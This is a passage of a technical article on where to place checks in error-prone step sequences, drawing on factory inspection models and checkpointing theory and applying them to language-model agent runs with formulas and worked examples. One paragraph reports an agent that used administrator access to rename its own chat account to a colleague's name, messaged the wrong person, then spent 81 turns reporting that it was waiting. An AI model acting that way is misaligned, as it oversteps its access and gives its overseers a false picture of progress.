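# Where to place checks in a sequence of error-prone steps: inspection models from manufacturing and computing, applied to AI agent runs

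## The placement problem and the quantities that decide it

Inspection placement is the problem of deciding where to check the work so far in a sequence of error-prone steps. Every check takes effort, but an unnoticed error spoils any later work that builds on it, and the later it is found, the more work is wasted. Checks can go after every step, only at the end, or at some points in between. Operations researchers have studied this choice for production lines since the 1960s, and computer scientists study a version of it for long programs on machines that sometimes fail. The same choice now arises for language-model agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, often over dozens or hundreds of steps.

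Most commercial agents leave checking to the end. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) reports that agent tasks often run to 30 steps and take 10 to 30 minutes, so one early mistake can force the user to redo everything. Confirming every step, however, takes the user about as much effort as doing the task by hand. In the study, 48 people supervised agents both with confirmation at the end and with confirmation at intermediate points chosen by a timing model. Tasks took 13.54% less time with intermediate confirmation, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it.

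That comparison leaves out the other extreme, checking at every step. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of a similar approach for a coding agent that averaged about 46 steps per task on 500 software-repair tasks. Sampling three candidate actions at every step and choosing the best multiplied the total cost by 2.26 or 3.35, depending on which model chose. Doing the same at only 3.4% of steps multiplied it by 1.09, assuming the small model that picked those steps costs nothing to run. The share of tasks solved stayed between 75% and 77% throughout, with a spread of a point or two between repetitions, so only the cost result is firm. Choosing among candidate actions differs slightly from checking completed work, but doing either at every step adds cost in the same way.

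### Two traditions

*Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* defines a production line as an ordered sequence of manufacturing operations, or stages, each of which can be followed by an inspection station. Items move through the line in batches. Each stage introduces defects independently, with a probability the planner knows, and only some defects are repairable. Most of the distinctive features of this tradition follow from there being many items. Past production supplies the defect rates, and each station serves the whole flow. The factory can scrap or rework a defective item while the others move on. The planner can also choose what fraction of the items to inspect at each point, although *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* shows that the cheapest plan is to inspect either all of them or none at any given point.

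*A survey on checkpointing strategies*, by Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, describes programs that run on so many processors that a failure occurs every few hours, even if each processor runs for years without trouble. The standard protection is the checkpoint, a saved state from which the program can resume. This is enough for crashes, which are obvious at once. A silent error, such as a flipped bit in memory, gives no signal when it happens, so the program continues with wrong numbers and the next checkpoint saves them. The remedy is to verify the state just before each save and, if the verification fails, to go back to the last state that passed. A long computation is a single job with no replacement, so it is not scrapped when an error is found. The theory assumes that errors strike at random, so redoing the same work will probably give the right result. The best interval between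 verified checkpoints then grows with the square root of the time between errors.

Manufacturing and computing also measure the loss from an error differently. On a production line, the loss is the material and labour already put into the item. In a computation, it is the time since the last good save. An agent run looks more like a computation because it is a single job, its state carries forward, and many of its errors are silent. It also resembles a production line, because its steps differ in kind and a person or a model can often fix a fault without redoing everything after it. However, agent runs lack the long record of defect rates for the same operations that factories have.

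### Steps, errors and checks in an agent run

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that assembles the model's input, calls the tools, tracks state and schedules checks. A run is the whole sequence of actions and results on one task, and a step is one model call or tool call within it.

One run they describe shows why steps need to be counted with some care. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of the run's 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message,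 changed anything outside the agent. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single step count defines a long task, and add that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. In the models, it is therefore best to define run length as the number of steps the task needs when nothing goes wrong, and to enter repeated steps as cost.

The engineering field of dependable computing distinguishes a fault (the cause), an error (a deviation in the state) and a failure (a breach of what the system was supposed to deliver). Here, a step goes wrong when it turns a correct state into an incorrect one. This can happen unnoticed, as when an agent's command has a plausible but incorrect effect and produces no error message (Althoubi, 2026, *Look Before You Leap*). In 88 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, most of them short, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through,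 and the median distance from there to the visible symptom was 67% of the run. A language model annotated the runs and no human has yet checked the annotations, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. Still, a gap that large means an intermediate check could save a lot of work.

A check is any act that tests whether the work so far is right, such as running a test suite, having a second model judge the work or having a person review it. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sort coding agents' checks by when they happen, who carries them out and what follows from them. They also found that agents ran a recognisable checking command after only 6.2% to 13.6% of the turns in which they changed a file, counting commands run before the next change or the end of the run. Checks are therefore likely to be few unless the builder of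 the harness schedules them.

### Notation and a standard case

Six quantities recur in the models. The last column gives a standard case.

| Symbol | Meaning | Standard case |
|---|---|---|
| n | number of steps in the run | 60 |
| ε | error rate per step: the probability that a step goes wrong, given that everything before it was right | 0.02 |
| k | segment length: the steps between one check and the next | to be chosen |
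| V | check cost, in steps of ordinary work | 2 |
| d | detection probability: the chance that a check rejects wrong work | 1 at first |
| f | false-reject probability: the chance that a check rejects right work | 0 at first |

The values are round but plausible. Zou and colleagues' agent averaged 58 steps on a harder subset of 202 tasks. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured an error rate of 0.049 per step for the model GPT-6 Astra on arithmetic with 16-digit numbers, where a yes-or-no check cost 0.874 of an ordinary model call. Checks can cost much more. When Zhang and colleagues had a separate model review finished work on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the review and resulting revisions added 13% to 25% to the cost of a run, which would equal about 8 to 15 extra steps in a 60-step run.

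As for d and f, Althoubi reports a program that inspects shell commands before they run and catches 95.8% of invalid ones while rejecting 10.0% of valid ones, so d = 0.958 and f = 0.10. These figures hold for invalid commands only. A valid command that does the wrong thing for the task is outside what the program tests, and d always belongs to a check together with a kind of error. (The computing literature calls d "recall". It pairs recall with precision, the share of rejections that are deserved, which depends on ε as well as on f.)

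A check saves work only if a failed result leads to some action. Scrapping discards the work and starts a new item or run. Rework, a factory term, sends a defective item back through the operation that caused the defect. Repair corrects the error found and keeps the rest of the work. Rollback discards everything since the last accepted checkpoint and redoes that stretch.

### The compounding formula

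Suppose nobody checks anything and no error ever heals by itself. The first step is right with probability 1 − ε. Given that, the second is right with probability 1 − ε, and so on down the run, which gives

P(the whole run is right) = (1 − ε)^n.

The multiplication requires ε to be the same at every step and in every run, but it needs no further assumption of independence because ε is conditional on all earlier steps being right. In the standard case, an error rate of 2% per step over 60 steps gives 0.98^60 ≈ 0.30, so about seven in ten unchecked runs end wrong. More than half have gone wrong by step 35. On average, about 34 of the 60 steps are correct and build on correct work, and the other 26 are wasted. Halving ε to 0.01 raises the chance of a correct result to 0.55.

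The formula predicts reasonably well on a task built to suit it. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra carry a number through 16 dependent steps of arithmetic. They forecast a success rate of 0.448 from the error rate in separate calibration runs, and 51 of 100 chains were correct, a little over one standard error above the forecast.

For more varied work, predictions miss by more and in both directions, as the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) notes of the field in general. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked subtasks, each a small job done through calls to a web service. Multiplying the success rates on the separate subtasks predicted 41.4% success for the longest chains, but the models achieved 74.4%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which covers only the last subtask and the earlier results that later ones depend on,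 so some errors do not count. Wan and colleagues also suggest that successes cluster, because a model that handles the early parts of a chain tends to handle the rest. Clustering alone can have a large effect. If half of all 60-step runs had ε = 0 and the other half ε = 0.04, the average error rate at the first step would still be 0.02, but 54% of runs would end correctly, compared with 30% if every run had ε = 0.02.

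*Beyond pass@1* (2026) instead reports a success rate lower than predicted. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks. At the same error rate per step, it would have solved 33.0% of tasks about four times as long, but it solved 22.2%. The paper attributes the shortfall to errors that persist once made. That seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because persistence after a first error does not make the first error more likely. An error rate that rises as a task goes on, or harder steps in long tasks, would explain the shortfall more directly.

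A constant error rate also implies a half-life, a task length at which the success probability falls to one half, and doubling the length squares that probability. Ord proposed this model for AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), measuring length by the time a human would need. In 2026 he concluded instead that the rate probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then showed that the usual curves of success against task length cannot distinguish the two possibilities, because a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant rate, can produce the same curve as a declining rate. Repeated runs of the same tasks provide more information. For placing checks, (1 − ε)^n is a baseline, useful mainly because one can work out all its consequences.

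### What a good placement achieves

The usual objective is to minimise expected cost while keeping the chance of a wrong final result acceptable. This can be done by setting a ceiling on that chance (Zhao and colleagues use 0.10) and choosing the cheapest placement that stays under it, or by assigning a cost to each wrong result and minimising the total. *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* covers both versions for factories.

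In the standard case with a perfect check, checking only at the end and restarting after each rejection takes about 208 steps of work on average, because each attempt takes 62 steps and passes with probability 0.30. Checking after every step and redoing failed steps at once takes about 184 on average, because each attempt at a step takes 3 steps of work, including the check, and passes with probability 0.98. Both approaches deliver a correct result, but both take more than three times the 60 steps the run would need without checks or repeated work.

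If the check at the end instead catches only 80% of wrong runs, 44% of attempts pass, more than before, and the expected cost falls to about 142 steps. But roughly one accepted result in three is now wrong. Someone who looked only at cost would prefer this worse check, so cost and final quality have to be separate goals. Mirchandani, Agnetis and Rebello likewise treat total cost, yield and the number of undetected faulty units as distinct objectives for the same line. A failed agent run can end with a wrong result or with none, and a user may mind a wrong result far more. Of the 95 failed runs in the full sample of Wang and colleagues, 72 ended with a wrong output and 23 with no answer to the task.

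The two goals can be combined into one number. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* uses the cost per good unit that the customer accepts. In the example with a single check at the end, the number of steps per right result is 208 with either the perfect or the weak check, because the attempts are the same and both checks let the same right runs through. Without a check, it is 202. The ratio therefore favours not checking unless it includes a penalty for wrong results that reach the user.

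## Inspection stations on a production line

### The serial-line model

On a serial line, all items go through the same operations in the same order. A factory that inspects unfinished items as well as finished ones spends more on inspection than one that inspects only finished products, but it loses less money on each item it discards. *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies in discrete-part manufacturing* (Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding, 2006) reviewed 58 papers on how to balance these costs.

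Trippi (1968), in *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, an MIT master's thesis, used a version with all the usual costs and published enough numbers for a reader to recompute the results. Any operation can cause both repairable defects and defects that ruin the item. The planner counts five costs:

- processing that the line wastes on items that are already ruined
- inspection, which consists of a fixed cost for each station and a cost for each test on each item
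- repairs
- scrapping ruined items, less whatever they fetch as salvage
- a penalty for each defective item that reaches a customer

The inspector at each station tests for every defect that could have arisen since the previous station and never misses one. The inspector repairs each defective item if possible and removes it otherwise, so every item that leaves a station is good. Just over half of the papers in the survey by Mandroli and colleagues assume perfect inspection, and fallible inspection requires a different model.

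The order of tests within a station also matters, because the inspector stops testing an item on finding a defect that ruins it. Trippi's rule is to run the tests in increasing order of cost divided by the probability of finding such a defect. For example, if a $1 test finds one in 5% of items and a $10 test finds one in 20%, the ratios are 20 and 50, so the $1 test goes first. The expected cost per item is then 1 + 0.95 × 10 = $10.50, compared with 10 + 0.80 × 1 = $10.80 in the reverse order. The proof compares any two neighbouring tests in this way and swaps them whenever that lowers the cost. The same rule applies to an agent's check that consists of several tests and ends at the first failure.

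### Why the cheapest plan inspects all items or none

Lindsay and Bishop showed in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (1964) that when costs are linear, the planner only has to decide whether to inspect every item or none at each point. Their proof covered defects that ruin an item, and White proved the same result for repairable defects in 1966.

The argument is short in outline. Choose one inspection point, hold the plan fixed everywhere else, and let x be the fraction of items inspected there, picked at random. Each inspected item has some expected cost from that point on, which we can call a. Each uninspected item has another, b. Neither depends on how many other items the inspector looks at, and nothing that happened earlier on the line depends on x. If N items arrive, the expected cost from that point on is

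N × [x·a + (1 − x)·b].

The cost is linear in x, so it is lowest at x = 0 or x = 1. Setting x to the cheaper of these values at each inspection point in turn never raises the cost, and it produces a plan of only zeros and ones. A fixed cost per station strengthens the result, because the factory pays it in full even if the station inspects only a few items.

The result fails when the cost of inspection rises faster than the number of items inspected, for example because inspectors have to work overtime. Suppose that catching all the faulty items in a batch would save $200, and that inspecting a fraction x of the batch costs 200x² dollars. Inspecting half the batch saves $100 and costs $50, for a net gain of $50, while inspecting all of it only breaks even. The result still holds when the unit cost falls with volume, because the total cost is then lowest when either nothing or everything is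 inspected. Mandroli and colleagues list only two papers with a nonlinear inspection cost in their classification, so the result applies to most of the literature.

Limited capacity has a similar effect. *Optimal inspection effort and scheduling for a manufacturing process with repair* (1995) models a single stage where inspection and repair add to the load on the production system and items have to queue. Queueing delays grow faster than the load, so the best plan is no longer to inspect either every item or none.

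A limit on the share of faulty output can also call for partial inspection. If an operation ruins 10% of items and the factory may ship at most 5% ruined, inspecting about 53% of all items is enough. Finally, the argument assumes that the planner knows the defect rates. If a machine can go out of adjustment unnoticed, inspecting a few items provides information about the rest, which may be reason enough to inspect them.

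### Finding the cheapest plan as a shortest path

With only zeros and ones left, a line of n operations still has 2^n possible plans. White showed in *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* (1969) how to find the cheapest without trying them all. The method treats a plan as a route through a network:

1. Draw a node for the start of the line, one for each possible inspection point, and one for the exit.
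2. Draw an arc from each node i to every later node j. The arc (i, j) stands for inspecting at j when the last inspection was at i.
3. Give each arc the expected cost of that choice, which includes inspection at j, the repairs made there, and the processing wasted since i. An arc to the exit carries the penalty for defective items shipped.
4. Find the cheapest route from start to exit. The nodes it passes through are the inspection points.

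This works because the cost of a segment depends only on its two ends. Every item that leaves a station is good, so nothing that happened before i affects what happens between i and j. This would not hold if inspectors missed defects.

Let B_i be the number of items not ruined after operation i, and c_m the cost of performing operation m on one item. Between stations at i and j, the line processes all B_i items, but only B_(m−1) of them are still unruined when operation m begins. The cost of wasted processing is therefore the sum of c_m × (B_i − B_(m−1)) over operations i+1 through j.

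Take a line with three operations and a batch of 100 items. Each operation ruins 10% of the good items it receives, so 90, 81 and 72.9 good items remain after the first, second and third. Processing an item costs $5 at each of the first two operations and $20 at the third. Inspecting an item costs $1, a ruined item has no salvage value, and shipping one costs $100. The arcs then cost, in dollars:

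| Last inspection | Next after operation 1 | Next after operation 2 | Next after operation 3 | No further inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 150 | 530 | 3,140 |
| After operation 1 | – | 90 | 270 | 1,890 |
| After operation 2 | – | – | 81 | 810 |
| After operation 3 | – | – | – | 0 |

The 530 in the first row, for example, consists of $100 for inspecting all 100 items, $50 for putting 10 ruined items through the second operation, and $380 for putting 19 ruined items through the third.

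Working from left to right gives the lowest cost of reaching each node. Node 1 costs 100. Node 2 costs 150 directly or 100 + 90 = 190 through node 1, so the direct arc is cheaper. Node 3 costs 530 directly, 100 + 270 = 370 through node 1, or 150 + 81 = 231 through node 2. The cheapest way to reach the exit is from node 3, at a total of 231. Tracing this route backwards gives inspections after operations 2 and 3. Inspecting after every operation would cost 271, and inspecting only at the end would cost 530. The best plan puts its intermediate station just before the expensive operation, so that no ruined item goes through that operation.

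For 48 operations there are about 281 trillion plans but only 1,225 arcs, and Trippi's programs solved a case of this size in 134 seconds on an IBM 7094. For a factory with only a few inspectors, White's second model has one copy of the inspection points for each inspector. Every arc leads to the next copy, so a route cannot use more inspectors than the factory has.

*Comments on "Shortest Route Models for Allocation of Inspection Effort"* (Kao, 1976) corrects a small error in White's paper. The arcs to the exit left out the processing wasted on items ruined after the last inspection. The correction did not change the best plan in White's example. The table above includes the cost of this wasted processing.

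### Forty-eight identical operations

Trippi's main experiment uses a line of 48 identical operations, with figures meant to be typical of electronics assembly. Each operation costs $0.20 per item, ruins 2% of items and gives 5% a repairable defect. A repair costs $2, each test costs $0.025, and a defective item that reaches a customer costs $20. A scrapped item brings in $0.05 for each operation completed on it. The thesis does not give the fixed cost of a station for this experiment, but $50 per batch of 1,000 items reproduces the published totals for one, two and four stations to the cent.

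With no inspection, the cost was $19,386. This is the penalty for defective items alone, because the thesis has the same omission as White's paper, and including the wasted processing would raise it to about $22,800. A single station at the end brought the cost down to $4,548. Two stations cost $3,775 and three cost $3,620. The optimum was four stations, at $3,580, placed after operations 10, 21, 34 and 48. (The thesis calls them stages 11, 22, 35 and 49, because its numbering starts with a dummy stage.)

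A fifth station added only 29 cents to the cost. Eight stations cost $3,662 and ten cost $3,740. Having too many stations raised the cost less than having too few. Six cost $19 more than the optimum, while two cost $195 more.

The thesis gives only total costs, but its formulas also show how those costs break down. The last column covers a station after every operation, a case Trippi did not run.

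| Cost per batch, in dollars | 1 station | 4 stations | 8 stations | 48 stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of stations | 50 | 200 | 400 | 2,400 |
| Tests | 776 | 776 | 776 | 776 |
| Repairs | 1,820 | 2,722 | 2,892 | 3,042 |
| Processing wasted on ruined items | 3,392 | 699 | 314 | 0 |
| Salvage | −1,490 | −817 | −720 | −642 |
| Total | 4,548 | 3,580 | 3,662 | 5,576 |

The total cost of tests does not change with the number of stations, because each inspector tests only for defects that could have arisen since the previous station. Total repair costs rise with more stations, because the factory repairs some items that a later operation then ruins. The first few stations prevent a lot of wasted processing, but by the eighth there is little left to prevent, and each further station still costs $50.

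Going from four stations, the optimum, to eight adds 2.3% to the total cost, which is why the thesis describes the cost as insensitive to placement. That percentage understates the effect, because $3,176 of the total would remain even if stations were free and stood after every operation. The optimum costs $404 more than this floor and eight stations cost $486 more, so doubling the number of stations raises the part of the cost that placement can influence by about 20%. That is still a small increase for using twice the optimal number of stations.

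The exact positions matter even less, as long as the stations are spread out. Four layouts with six stations differed in cost by less than 0.1%, but all four were close to evenly spaced, so the comparison does not test lopsided plans. The same formulas give a cost of $3,856 for four stations after operations 5, 10, 15 and 48, which is 7.7% above the optimum and worse than two well-placed stations.

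In the best plan, the gaps between stations widen slightly along the line, from 10 operations to 14. Only 379 of the 1,000 items survive to the end, so a late station prevents less waste for the same fixed cost.

### More expensive steps and more expensive stations

In a second experiment, Trippi raised the processing cost steadily along the line, from $0.10 at the first operation to $2.45 at the last, and kept everything else the same. The optimal number of stations rose from four to 18. The first station came after operation 5, most of the next ones were three operations apart, and from operation 30 onwards there was one after every second operation. A plan limited to two stations cost $12,443, compared with $4,551 for the plan with 18.

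In this experiment, the cost of an operation rose along the line, and the average cost also became about six times as high, at about $1.28. If every operation cost that average, the formulas would give 19 stations. The higher average therefore explains the larger number of stations, and the rise along the line explains why they are closer together near the end.

Changes in the fixed cost of a station had less effect. On a line of ten operations at $1 each, the best plan had ten stations when each station cost $10 or $15, five at every price tried from $20 to $50, and four at $60 and $70. The drop from ten to five happened at about $17. A planner who knew only that a station cost between $20 and $50 could still have chosen the best number of stations.

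### When final inspection alone is best

Inspection at the very end is nearly always worthwhile if faulty output is expensive. In the 48-operation example, moving the last station forward by one operation would let through new defects in 7% of items, at a cost of $1.40 for each item in the batch at that point. Whether to inspect anywhere else depends on a comparison that Trippi derives by subtracting the cost of one plan from the other. Final inspection alone is cheaper than adding a station after operation r if

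F + T + (B_r − B_n) × R > (B_0 − B_r) × (W − S).

The left side gives the costs of the extra station. F is its fixed cost, T is the cost of any additional testing, R is the average cost of repairing an item's defects from the first r operations, and B_r − B_n is the number of items that are repaired but later ruined. The right side gives the saving. The first r operations ruin B_0 − B_r items, and removing these early avoids the processing cost W of the remaining operations but gives up the salvage value S that those operations would have added.

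The inequality has to hold for every possible r. It tends to hold when errors are rare, when little work remains after them, or when scrap sells for nearly what the factory has spent on it. The 48-operation line is far from meeting it. A second station would save money there if it cost less than about $823 per batch, which is over sixteen times its actual cost.

The test compares final inspection only with plans that add one station, so it could miss a case where two extra stations are worthwhile but one is not. Trippi ruled this out by assuming that cost first falls and then rises with the number of stations, as it did in the experiments. The assumption is unnecessary when no defects can be repaired and each station has a fixed price. In that case, each added station saves processing only on items ruined since the previous station, so it never saves more than it would as the only extra station.

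### From a batch to a single run

For an agent there is no batch to sample from, so the fraction x becomes the probability of checking at a given point in the run. The straight-line argument still holds. If the error rates are known, deciding at random whether to check cannot lower the expected cost. The exceptions also carry over. For example, when one person reviews the work of many agents, the runs queue for that person's limited capacity, and the best policy may be to review only some of them.

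The widening gaps do not carry over, because they come from a shrinking batch. More importantly, an agent that fails a check usually does the work again, whereas the factory in White's model discards the item. Raviv (2012), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Maximizing the Expected Profit*, adapted the network to a line that sends rejected items back to the beginning of the segment. Let P be the probability that every step between i and j goes right. The number of attempts until one succeeds then averages 1/P, and each attempt costs the work in the segment plus one inspection. The arc therefore costs

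(cost of the steps from i + 1 to j + cost of the check at j) / P.

Any fixed cost per station is added separately. Like ε, Raviv's success probabilities are conditional on all earlier steps being right, so the formula does not require errors to be independent.

In the three-operation example, with the same costs and 10% error rate, the best plan changes if the line must redo a single item until it is right. Checking after every operation costs 6/0.9 + 6/0.9 + 21/0.9 = $36.67. Checking only after operations 2 and 3, the best plan when ruined items were scrapped, costs 11/0.81 + 21/0.9 = $36.91, so the extra check after operation 1 now saves about $0.25. Checking only at the end costs 31/0.729 = $42.52.

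This is because redoing a segment also repeats the good work done before the error. Kao wanted to count such work as waste in White's model too. That seems to be a mistake for a batch of fixed size, because the factory pays for work on still-good items wherever it puts the stations. Counting that work would make frequent inspection look better than it is. When an agent restarts a segment, however, the repeated work is wasted, and the amount depends directly on where the checks are.

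Tests in the 48-operation example have a constant cost, but the cost of reviewing an agent's work often has a fixed part, such as starting a test environment, and a part that grows with the amount of new work. In Raviv's formula, the growing part has the same effect as a higher cost per step. Suppose a check costs as much as one step plus a tenth of a step for each step it covers. After ten steps, the check costs as much as two steps, but its best placement is the same as for a check with a constant cost of 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91 steps. A planner who used V = 2 would therefore check too rarely.

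An agent's later steps can cost more than its early ones because the model has to read a longer history each time. If the cost of a check stayed constant, this would favour placing checks closer together near the end, as in Trippi's second experiment. But if the checker has to read the same growing history, its cost rises too, and there is much less reason to place the later checks closer together.

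Nobody knows an agent's error rates as well as manufacturers know their defect rates, so it matters how much the best inspection plan depends on the error rates. Raviv varied the success rate per operation from 0.9 to 0.995 on a line of 100 machines. Stations became sparser as the operations became more reliable, but small changes in the rate hardly changed where they were placed, and some positions had a station throughout the range. Raviv maximised profit per unit of time, which also depends on how fast the machines and inspectors work, so the result is only indirect evidence about cost.

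The planner can also use the network to require a check before a certain step. Raviv's example is a circuit board that inspectors cannot easily reach once it is inside a laptop. The planner deletes every arc that would skip the required inspection and solves the remaining network as before. In an agent run, the same deletion would force a check before the agent sends a message or erases data.

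## How often to check when failed work is redone

Raviv's network can handle a line where every operation differs. When all steps are alike and every failed segment is redone from the last checkpoint, a formula gives the best interval between checks. Computer scientists first derived such a formula for crashes and later adapted it to silent errors. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues derived an exact version for language-model agents.

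### Crashes, which everyone notices at once

In the early 1970s, operators used rules of thumb to decide how often a long computing job should save its state. *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) gave a formula for the time between saves.

Let C be the cost of saving a checkpoint and λ the failure rate, the average number of crashes per unit of work. Suppose the job saves after every W units of work. The saves then add C/W to the cost of each unit. A crash destroys the work since the last save, which is half a segment on average, so crashes add about λ × W/2. The total overhead per unit of work is

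C/W + λW/2.

The first term falls as W grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −C/W² + λ/2, to zero gives

W = √(2C/λ).

At this interval, the job spends as much time on saves as it loses to crashes. This derivation follows Bautista-Gomez and colleagues. Young reached the same result by averaging the lost time over all possible crash times.

Young's example was an IBM 360/50 computer that took 15 seconds per save and failed about once every 14.7 hours of running time. The formula gives one save about every 21 minutes. At that interval, saves and repeated work each add about 1.2% to the running time. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), researchers and practitioners have used Young's interval for fifty years. That paper counts only the time a save holds up the job, which is typically a few seconds on large systems, although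 the whole save takes several minutes in the background.

The formula is an approximation that works when crashes are rare. In *Fault tolerance techniques for high-performance computing*, Dongarra, Herault and Robert compare three published versions that differ in small terms, and say that none of them is correct. All three agree when the time between crashes is long compared with the time a save or restart takes.

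*A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) gives a fuller model than Young's, allowing for several crashes in one segment and for crashes during a restart. In one set of simulations, a save took 5 minutes and a restart took 10. With a crash every 24 hours, the best interval was 117 minutes, compared with 120 from Young's formula. With a crash every 15 minutes, the best interval was 9.1 minutes, compared with 12 from Young's formula. The restart time had no effect on the best interval in the fuller model, because the job must restart after every crash wherever the saves are.

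Daly also found that a job using the slightly corrected interval √(2C/λ) − C takes at most 4.4% longer than it would with the exact optimum, provided that a save takes less than about half the average time between crashes.

### Silent errors, which only a check finds

Young listed operator errors, programming errors and data errors among the failures the interval covers, but the derivation assumes somebody notices each failure as soon as it occurs. This assumption is reasonable for a crash but not for a silent error.

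The remedy is to check the state just before each save, so a verified checkpoint costs V + C. It would be natural to put this sum into Young's formula in place of C and leave everything else alone. However, the loss from each error also changes. A crash stops the job where it happens, on average in the middle of the segment, so the job loses half a segment. A silent error stops nothing. Whether it happens at the first step of the segment or the last, the job runs on to the check, fails it, and loses the whole segment. The overhead per unit of work is therefore

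(V + C)/W + λW,

which is lowest at

W = √((V + C)/λ).

Young's formula includes a factor of 2 because a crash loses half a segment of work on average. The factor disappears for silent errors because the whole segment must be redone. Suppose an error occurs every 50 steps on average and a verified checkpoint takes as much work as two steps. If the errors were crashes and each save took the same work, the best interval would be about 14 steps and the overhead about 28%. With silent errors, the best interval is 10 steps and the overhead is about 40%.

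An agent run can suffer both kinds of error. A tool may stop responding, which the harness notices, and the model may misread a result, which nobody notices. Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing general-purpose algorithms to cope with fail-stop and silent errors*, derived one formula for the mixture. With crash rate λ_F and silent error rate λ_S, the best interval is approximately

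W = √(2(V + C)/(λ_F + 2λ_S)).

A silent error wastes twice as much work as a crash, so it gets twice the weight in deciding how often to check. If 1% of an agent's steps crash, 2% go wrong silently and a verified checkpoint takes as long as two steps, the best interval between checkpoints is about nine steps.

Benoit and colleagues also considered a case in which saving takes much longer than checking. A coding agent can usually save its files quickly, but copying a whole virtual machine or a large database may take longer than a quick test. The agent should then check several times per save, because an early check can stop a segment that already contains an error before it runs to the end. With silent errors alone, the best number of checks per save is about √(C/V), where C is the time to save and V is the time to check, so a save that takes nine times as long as a check calls for three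 checks. In one of their examples, where a save took 20 times as long as a check and both kinds of error occurred, three checks per save reduced the overhead only modestly, from 56% to 51%.

### The exact cost for an agent run

The formulas so far treat work as continuous and errors as rare, but an agent works in discrete steps and its error rate may be several percent. Zhao and colleagues therefore calculated the exact cost of a run with rollback, assuming a perfect check and a constant error rate per step.

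For a segment of k equal steps, Raviv's formula gives a cost of (k + V)/(1 − ε)^k. A run of n steps contains n/k segments, so the expected cost is

T(k) = (n/k)(k + V)(1 − ε)^(−k).

The formula is exact if k divides n. Otherwise, the last segment is shorter and has its own term. If saving the state also has a cost, adding it to V gives a good approximation. (It slightly overstates the cost, because the agent saves only after a check that passes.)

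Equal segments are best here. The work needed to complete a segment, including any redone work, rises faster and faster as the segment gets longer, so moving a check one step away from an even division adds more work to the longer segment than it saves on the shorter one.

To find the best k, it is easiest to take logarithms. With β = −ln(1 − ε), which is close to ε when errors are rare,

ln(T/n) = ln(1 + V/k) + βk.

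The derivative is β − V/(k(k + V)). It is zero when k² + Vk = V/β, and solving this quadratic equation gives

k* = ½(√(V² + 4V/β) − V).

A quick approximation is k* ≈ √(V/ε) − V/2, which is the formula for silent errors minus half the cost of a check. The best whole number is one of the two nearest k*, one on either side, or 1 if k* is below 1.

k* does not depend on the length of the run, so an agent with the same error rate and the same check should use the same interval in a run of 60 steps as in one of 600, apart from small adjustments to make the segments fit. At the optimum, the extra work is about 2√(Vε) as a share of the necessary work. Cutting either the work per check or the error rate to a quarter therefore roughly halves this overhead.

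### The cost curve in the standard case

With n = 60, ε = 0.02 and V = 2, the quick formula gives 10 − 1 = 9 steps, and the exact one also gives 9.0. The table divides the expected total work into the 60 necessary steps, the checks that an error-free run would still need, and everything that errors add, including repeated checks.

| Steps between checks (k) | Necessary work | Checks without errors | Added by errors | Expected cost |
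|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 120 | 4 | 184 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 6 | 106 |
| 6 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| 10 | 60 | 12 | 16 | 88 |
| 15 | 60 | 8 | 24 | 92 |
| 30 | 60 | 4 | 53 | 117 |
| 60 | 60 | 2 | 146 | 208 |

Nine does not divide 60. The nearest even plan has seven segments of eight or nine steps and also costs 88.

Checking after every step and checking only at the end both use more than twice the resources of the best plan, the first because of the checks and the second because of the repeated work.

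In between is a flat optimum, where moderately misplacing the checks adds little to the total. Halving or doubling the best interval adds 8% or 9%. As with Trippi's production line, the percentage understates the effect, because the total includes 60 unavoidable steps. The best plan adds 28 steps to those 60, while checking every 15 steps adds 32, which raises the avoidable part by 14%.

Averages also don't show how much the total work varies between runs. If the agent checks only at the end, the standard deviation is about 175 steps, because an unlucky run may need six or seven complete attempts. With a check every ten steps, it is about 15. This difference may matter as much as the average to someone with a fixed budget or a deadline.

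Longer runs make a single final check much worse. At 120 steps, a run checked every ten steps takes 176 units of work, twice as much as before. A run checked only at the end takes about 1,380, because only 9% of attempts pass.

### Tests on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on the same 16-step arithmetic chains they had used to test compounding, again with the calibrated error rate of 0.049 per step. At each step, GPT-6 Astra multiplied a number by a given constant, added another constant and kept the last 16 digits.

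In the first test, a program checked each segment and was never wrong. The program's work had no natural equivalent in model calls, so the experimenters counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 calls. The best intervals were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as predicted. The average number of attempts per segment was also close to the forecast: 1.21 against 1.22 for segments of four steps, and 2.08 against 2.23 for segments of 16.

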